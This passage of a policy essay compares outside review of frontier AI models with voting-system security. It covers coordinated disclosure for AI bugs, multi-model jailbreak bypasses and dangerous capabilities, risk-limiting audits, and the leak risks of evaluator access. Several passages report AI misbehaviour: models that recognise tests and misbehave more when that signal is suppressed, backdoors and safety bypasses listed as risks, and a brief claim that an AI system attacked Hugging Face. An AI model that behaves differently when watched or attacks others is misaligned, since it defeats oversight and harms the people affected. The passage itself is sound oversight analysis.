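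Swiss Post received over 1,100 reports about one specialised product, under a narrow definition of a flaw. A centre that accepted every kind of complaint about every popular chatbot would probably receive far more, and would be overwhelmed without strict sorting. It would also hold a collection of working attacks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

In 2026 parts of such a system exist, but they do not fit together:

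- **Developers' own programmes:** OpenAI and Anthropic both accept reports, but each handles only its own products.
- **The CERT Coordination Center:** It accepts reports of AI security flaws. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several leading developers, so one body can already do part of what the paper proposed.
- **The Frontier Model Forum:** Members of this industry group, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They share it with each other, not with the public or outside researchers.
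- **Incident laws:** California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The European Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for serious incidents.

The incident rules mostly apply once something has gone badly wrong. They usually don't cover a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw before anyone has exploited it, which is when a warning would be most useful.

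### Three AI findings that need different handling

#### A security bug that the developer can patch

Suppose a tester notices that an AI service sometimes shows customers each other's conversations. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 over a similar leak, in which a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's chats.

A tester who finds a bug should tell the developer the same day and stop testing once there is enough evidence to prove it. If the bug is in shared software, its maintainers need to know as well. The developer should tell affected customers promptly, without waiting for the tester to publish.

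The ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure work well here. A developer can often repair its own servers within days, so 90 days is a generous limit. The tester could reasonably publish the flaw and the method soon after the fix, because the vulnerable version is gone. Other customers' data should stay private permanently. If the bug is in a program that customers install on their own computers, they need some extra time to update it.

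#### A bypass that works on many models

Suppose the tester finds a way around the safeguards of models from six developers. If the tester tells only one, that company's fix or announcement could alert attackers while the other five remain exposed. A coordinator should therefore notify all six on the same day and set one publication date, perhaps 45 days away, that no company can postpone alone. Each developer needs to see only the evidence about its own model, so that a leak at one does not expose the rest.

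Some of the six developers may have released their models' weights. Those developers can improve the next version but cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting until every copy is safe would mean never publishing. On the agreed date, the tester should report that the bypass exists, which models it affected, and how often it worked before and after the developers' fixes. Only the coordinator and vetted researchers should have the exact prompts while those prompts still work on widely used models.

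Withholding the details of a bypass is more secretive than what the Swiss voting researchers did in 2019, when they released a worked demonstration of their attack. The added secrecy is reasonable because a downloaded model, unlike Swiss Post's system, cannot be withdrawn. Most readers could not check the claim themselves, so the coordinator should have someone else reproduce the bypass before publication. A developer that disputes the result can have its objection published beside it.

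#### A dangerous capability that no patch removes

The hardest case is when an external evaluator finds, before release, that a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Further training and filters may make the model refuse, but it probably still has the knowledge, and someone could find a new way around these safeguards and extract it. The decision is therefore whether to release the model and, if so, to whom and with what protection.

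The evaluator should immediately tell the developer, including someone with the authority to stop the release. It should also tell a government body with the right expertise, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, within days and before the release decision. The evaluator's contract has to allow this in advance, because a developer under commercial pressure is unlikely to grant permission then. Other developers should get a general warning about the kind of task involved, since their next models may well be able to do it too. If the developer disputes the finding, a second evaluator can repeat the tests in confidence.

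The test questions, the model's answers and anything resembling instructions should stay private indefinitely. In ordinary disclosure, the details can be published once a fix makes them harmless, but no fix does that here. The public can still learn what kind of danger the evaluator found, how confident the evaluator is and what the developer decided to do. Anthropic published roughly this much in May 2025, when it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. The developer should publish a statement like that by the time it releases the model, and the evaluator should be free to publish it if the developer does not. A developer may have good reason to redact how the evaluator reached its conclusion, but it has no good reason to redact the conclusion.

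## Where does the comparison with voting break down?

An AI model's inner workings are harder to understand than a voting machine's. A model also changes much faster, is more dangerous if stolen, and can do harm before any outsider can test it. Officials can recount paper ballots, but most of what a model does has no similar check. These differences weaken the case for publishing models in full and limit what a safe harbour can achieve. Several also strengthen the case for letting outsiders examine developers from within.

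### Reading code and reading weights

The researchers who read the Swiss voting code could point to the lines that made its shuffle proof worthless. Haines and colleagues also noted that the decryption proof in the formal security report from Scytl, the vendor, appeared to be correct, but that the system used a different one.

A model's weights contain no lines of code, and nobody can yet read them and predict how the model will behave. This is a good argument against copying the Swiss publication rule. Publishing a model may help criminals more than examiners, because a criminal only has to run it, while an examiner has to understand it. Some developers already release their weights, and researchers still have to test those models to find out what they do.

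Research on models' internals is narrowing the gap. Anthropic says its methods can put some of a model's inner workings into plain language, which makes dishonest reasoning easier to detect. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites the company's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. But these methods give only a partial view of a model, and an examiner cannot yet use them to rule out bad behaviour.

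The weights are only part of what an examiner can read. The filters, the monitoring software and the code that runs the training are ordinary programs. If a monitoring program skips one of the company's internal tools, an examiner can find the omission in the code, much as the Swiss researchers found one in voting software. The difference between weights and ordinary code weakens the case for publishing weights, but the case for inspecting the software around them is about as strong as it was for voting.

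### Checking an election without trusting the software

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, named the property that makes elections checkable. A voting system is software independent if an unnoticed error in its software cannot change the outcome undetectably. Rivest (2008), in a paper with the same title, offers a thought experiment in which an attacker can secretly replace all the software. If the attacker can then change the winner without fear of detection, the system is not software independent.

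A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots is software independent because officials can count the same ballots by hand, while a paperless touchscreen is not. Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if officials can also correct the result without rerunning the election, as paper often allows. Federal guidelines now require software independence; earlier versions permitted it but did not require it, according to the EAC's *VVSG Comparison* (2025). Louisiana is the only state that still uses electronic machines without a paper trail, according to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

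Paper ballots help only if they record what voters chose. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, consider a hacked ballot-marking device that changes 5 per cent of the votes in a contest. If 7 per cent of voters check their printed ballots carefully, the device still changes 4.65 per cent of the votes without being noticed, and only one voter in 285 complains. Those voters cannot prove that they did not press the wrong button, so officials would be unlikely to cancel the election.

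Appel and Stark therefore want more than software independence. They want a voting system to always produce public evidence that a result is untrustworthy when a software error has made it wrong, and to let officials prove that a correct result is right. They think hand-marked ballots meet both standards, as long as officials guard the ballots and check that they did so.

#### How a risk-limiting audit works

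In a risk-limiting audit, officials inspect randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported winner. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. MIT Election Lab warns that people often mistake the risk limit for the chance that the outcome is wrong.

One method, called BRAVO, works like a running score. Suppose the machines report that Ana beat Ben by 60 per cent to 40. The score starts at 1. Each ballot drawn for Ana multiplies it by 1.2, which is her reported share divided by one half, and each ballot for Ben multiplies it by 0.8. Two ballots for Ana and one for Ben give

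1.2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.152.

With a risk limit of 10 per cent, the officials stop when the score reaches 10.

If the contest was actually a tie, the score doesn't tend to rise, because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. The chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten, and even smaller if Ben actually won. If the machines were right, the score reaches 10 after about 120 ballots on average, however many people voted. For a result of 52 to 48, it takes about 2,900 ballots.

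As of August 2026, seven states required risk-limiting audits and 36 required traditional audits, which usually check a fixed share of ballots or machines. After Georgia's May primary, the secretary of state rolled ten-sided dice in public to choose which batches to count by hand, Governing reported.

#### Does AI have an equivalent?

The comparison breaks down where there is no independent way to check a model's behaviour. An election has a correct result, fixed by the ballots, but nobody has a record of what a model should have done in millions of conversations. Some tasks can be checked. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can verify, the user does not need to trust the model. But evaluators mostly worry about behaviour for which no such check exists.

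For AI models, the closest equivalent to a ballot audit is for outsiders to review a random sample of the developer's logs. That would catch common problems but probably miss rare ones. An audit of 120 ballots can confirm a 60–40 win because an error would have to switch about one vote in ten to change the winner, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen can do the damage in one conversation. Reviewing logs also can't undo an attack, whereas a recount can still put the right candidate in office.

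A developer could argue from this that voting researchers were free to publish because paper records limited the harm, and that AI researchers should say less. But the Johns Hopkins and Princeton teams published flaws in machines that had no paper record, and Appel and Stark say recognition of that weakness has led all but a handful of states to give up such machines. The argument is still a fair reason to withhold a working attack that nobody can block.

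The lack of an independent check on frontier models is a poor reason to refuse outsiders access to them. Rivest thought that if officials certified software-dependent voting systems at all, they should demand far more of them, including a formal proof of correctness and public source code. No developer can supply such a proof for a frontier model. Rivest also warned that testing is unreliable if malicious code can detect whether it is running in a test or a real election. AI evaluators now have a similar problem with models that recognise tests. Without an independent check, deep access is more important in AI than it was in voting, even though the results will be less conclusive.

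### Ten-year machines and models that change in weeks

The EAC adopted its current guidelines in February 2021, accredited the first laboratory to test against them in December 2022, and certified the first system in July 2025. Six Virginia jurisdictions were due to use that system for the first time in November 2026, according to Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard*. The EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026) explains some of the delay. Certifying a new system can involve 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests, and the manufacturer typically pays the laboratory about $1 million. Even clerical corrections to Hart's software listings went to the EAC, which approved them in January 2026.

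American voting equipment has lasted 9.7 years on average, so a review that takes several months is still useful when it ends. An AI developer may have replaced a model by then, or changed its filters without telling anyone. Users who discussed Anthropic's Fable 5 under *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 forum post, could not always reproduce the blocks that others reported. One found that a topic that had triggered the filters was not blocked in Anthropic's coding tool.

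Certifying each version of a model, as the EAC does with voting systems, could do harm because developers would have to wait for permission to fix a safeguard. As happened in Georgia, a known flaw can remain for a long time when every fix needs approval.

Outsiders can still examine things that change more slowly than the models, such as how a company tests them and who can overrule a warning. Evaluators who stay on between releases can also follow changes as they happen. Swiss reviewers already plan their work around a year's schedule of voting software updates. The speed of AI development makes product certification a less useful practice to borrow from voting, and it adds to the case for keeping reviewers in place.

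The digital fingerprints used in voting certification would transfer well to AI. A manufacturer deposits a copy of its software with a fingerprint that officials can use to check other copies. An AI evaluator usually cannot tell whether the model it tested last week is the one customers use today. A developer could give evaluators fingerprints of its model and filters and tell them when either changed, although only someone with access to the servers could confirm that the fingerprints matched the system in use.

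### What a leak would cost

The best reason to be more careful with access to AI than with access to voting systems is that a thief who copies a model's weights has the product itself. The thief can pass it to others, and the developer cannot get it back. Stealing a voting machine's source code is not enough to change a vote, because the thief still has to reach the machines.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to work out which kinds of access carry which dangers. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. They describe seven risks:

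- **Model theft:** Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers, which is called distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** Someone gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak or with instructions hidden in a document.
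- **Accidental exposure:** Sensitive material leaks by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** Someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** An evaluator's access stays open after the work ends, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponizing a model as a possible result of these. They then rate each kind of access against each risk in an access–risk matrix, part of which is shown in the table.

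| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Seeing evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

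Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They rest largely on expert judgement, and Google supported the project. Some also need interpreting. For example, the high rating for safety bypass matters little when an evaluator has an ordinary account, because any customer can try the same jailbreaks, but it matters much more if the developer has switched the safeguards off. The matrix has no row for staff interviews or records of how fast research is going, although evidence of that kind led to Anthropic's redactions.

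The clearest case of a leak through research access is LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had given the researchers copies of the model, and a developer can avoid doing that by having evaluators work on site or through an interface.

Other incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe did not involve evaluators. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about its AI data centres. OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models through large numbers of automated queries. Shutting out evaluators would not have prevented either. Companies disclose few incidents, though, so some leaks may be missing from this record.

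The proposed precautions include keeping weights in secure hardware that blocks exports, recording evaluators' sessions, and making their logins expire automatically. Evaluators would also have to delete the data afterwards. Contracts would require them to tell the developer within a set number of hours if they found a model ability that someone could misuse.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the risks call for "not a blanket restriction but a shared, risk-informed framework". Security concerns should therefore affect where and how an evaluation takes place, but should not block one that is critical to safety. But some precautions reduce what an evaluator can find. For example, the framework recommends limiting access to a defined task, which protects secrets but can stop an evaluator from following up an unexpected clue.

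A leak would do more harm with a frontier AI model than with a voting system, which weakens the Swiss lesson that anyone should be able to download the system. This difference does little to weaken the lesson from California, where Bowen's reviewers kept the vendors' code confidential and the public still got the reviewers' findings.

### Governments can refuse a voting machine

The EAC's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* says that federal law requires the agency to provide for both certifying and decertifying voting systems. Federal certification is voluntary, but almost every state has its own approval process. In Texas, independent examiners inspect each system and question the manufacturer, and the secretary of state has never overruled their recommendation. Maryland approves a single system for the whole state, so a vendor whose system is not chosen cannot supply any county there. North Carolina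 requires manufacturers to post a bond or letter of credit that can pay for a new election if their equipment makes one necessary.

California's secretary of state could demand a voting machine for examination and stop all sales in the state if the vendor refused. No American official has that power over AI developers, which sell mostly to private customers around the world. A sceptic can fairly say that the Californian review worked because the government controlled the market, and that it offers little guidance for markets the government doesn't control.

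But Congress created the federal certification programme only in 2002, after a disputed election, and legislators could create similar powers over AI. The European Union already has some. The US government has also shown that it can stop a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that on 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models for every customer. However, the order gave no outsider a right to examine the models. The difference in leverage weakens the lesson about ordered access for now, but a new law could restore much of the lesson's force.

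#### The case for government-only access

An executive order, published ten days before the directive, created a voluntary preview that lets the US government see the most capable models before any other partner. The threshold for which models are covered is classified.

There is a reasonable case for going further and giving access only to governments. Officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons that most outside evaluators cannot see. Governments do not compete with developers, and they can act on what they find. Each extra organisation with access also gives thieves another target.

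The main problem with giving access only to governments is that the public would have to trust a second secretive institution. RUSI objects that nobody outside can see the criteria for the American preview, whereas the EU has published the legal basis for its access. RUSI also warns of capture, because companies that want government contracts have a reason to offer access as a favour, and officials could come to shape what the companies sell. Governments may also withhold what they find, as when the federal government examined Puerto Rico's voting machines and did not publish the report. Governments are well placed to handle the most dangerous findings, but they can do so without excluding independent evaluators from everything else.

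### Risks that begin before release

A voting machine can change an election only after it leaves the vendor's warehouse. By then, counties own many such machines, and researchers may be able to buy one. An AI model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as OpenAI's systems did when they attacked Hugging Face. Uninvited testers cannot buy such a model or open an account to use it, so a safe harbour does not help them.

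*Model access for third-parties* argues that outsiders are likely to fall further behind a developer's own staff. It gives five reasons:

- Developers may never release their best models.
- Staff get new models earlier.
- Safeguards may block outsiders' work but not insiders'.
- Outsiders may be unable to afford heavy use.
- Staff can train a model for their own tasks.

The post estimates that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Even a fixed delay would matter more if progress sped up. In one forecast it uses, the best internal model of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up only ninefold. These figures are speculative, and the post says they probably overstate the gap because outsiders do other kinds of work too.

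Some of the gap in access already exists. A commenter whose team studies how to control AI systems wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had become "a huge issue" for its research. Another commenter wrote that Apollo did not have a version of Fable without strict filters on AI research. Developers sometimes make exceptions, as when OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions so that METR could test it before release.

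Permission to test a model also differs from permission to use it for one's own work. An evaluator may be allowed only to test the model, and would then have to check a company's records with weaker tools than its staff used to produce them. This handicap would grow if AI systems produced most of those records at great speed.

The closest voting precedent is the Swiss review whose team visited the six people who ran the system and found that each had access to all four control components. Nobody could have learned this by buying a machine or reading the code, and the team could visit only because the state had commissioned the review. Uninvited tests of released models may still give hints about unreleased ones, since developers often reuse training methods. But the danger of internal use weakens the lesson about uninvited research and strengthens the lessons about contracted and ordered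 access. Evaluators also need to know which models a company is using internally, because they cannot ask to examine a model they don't know exists.
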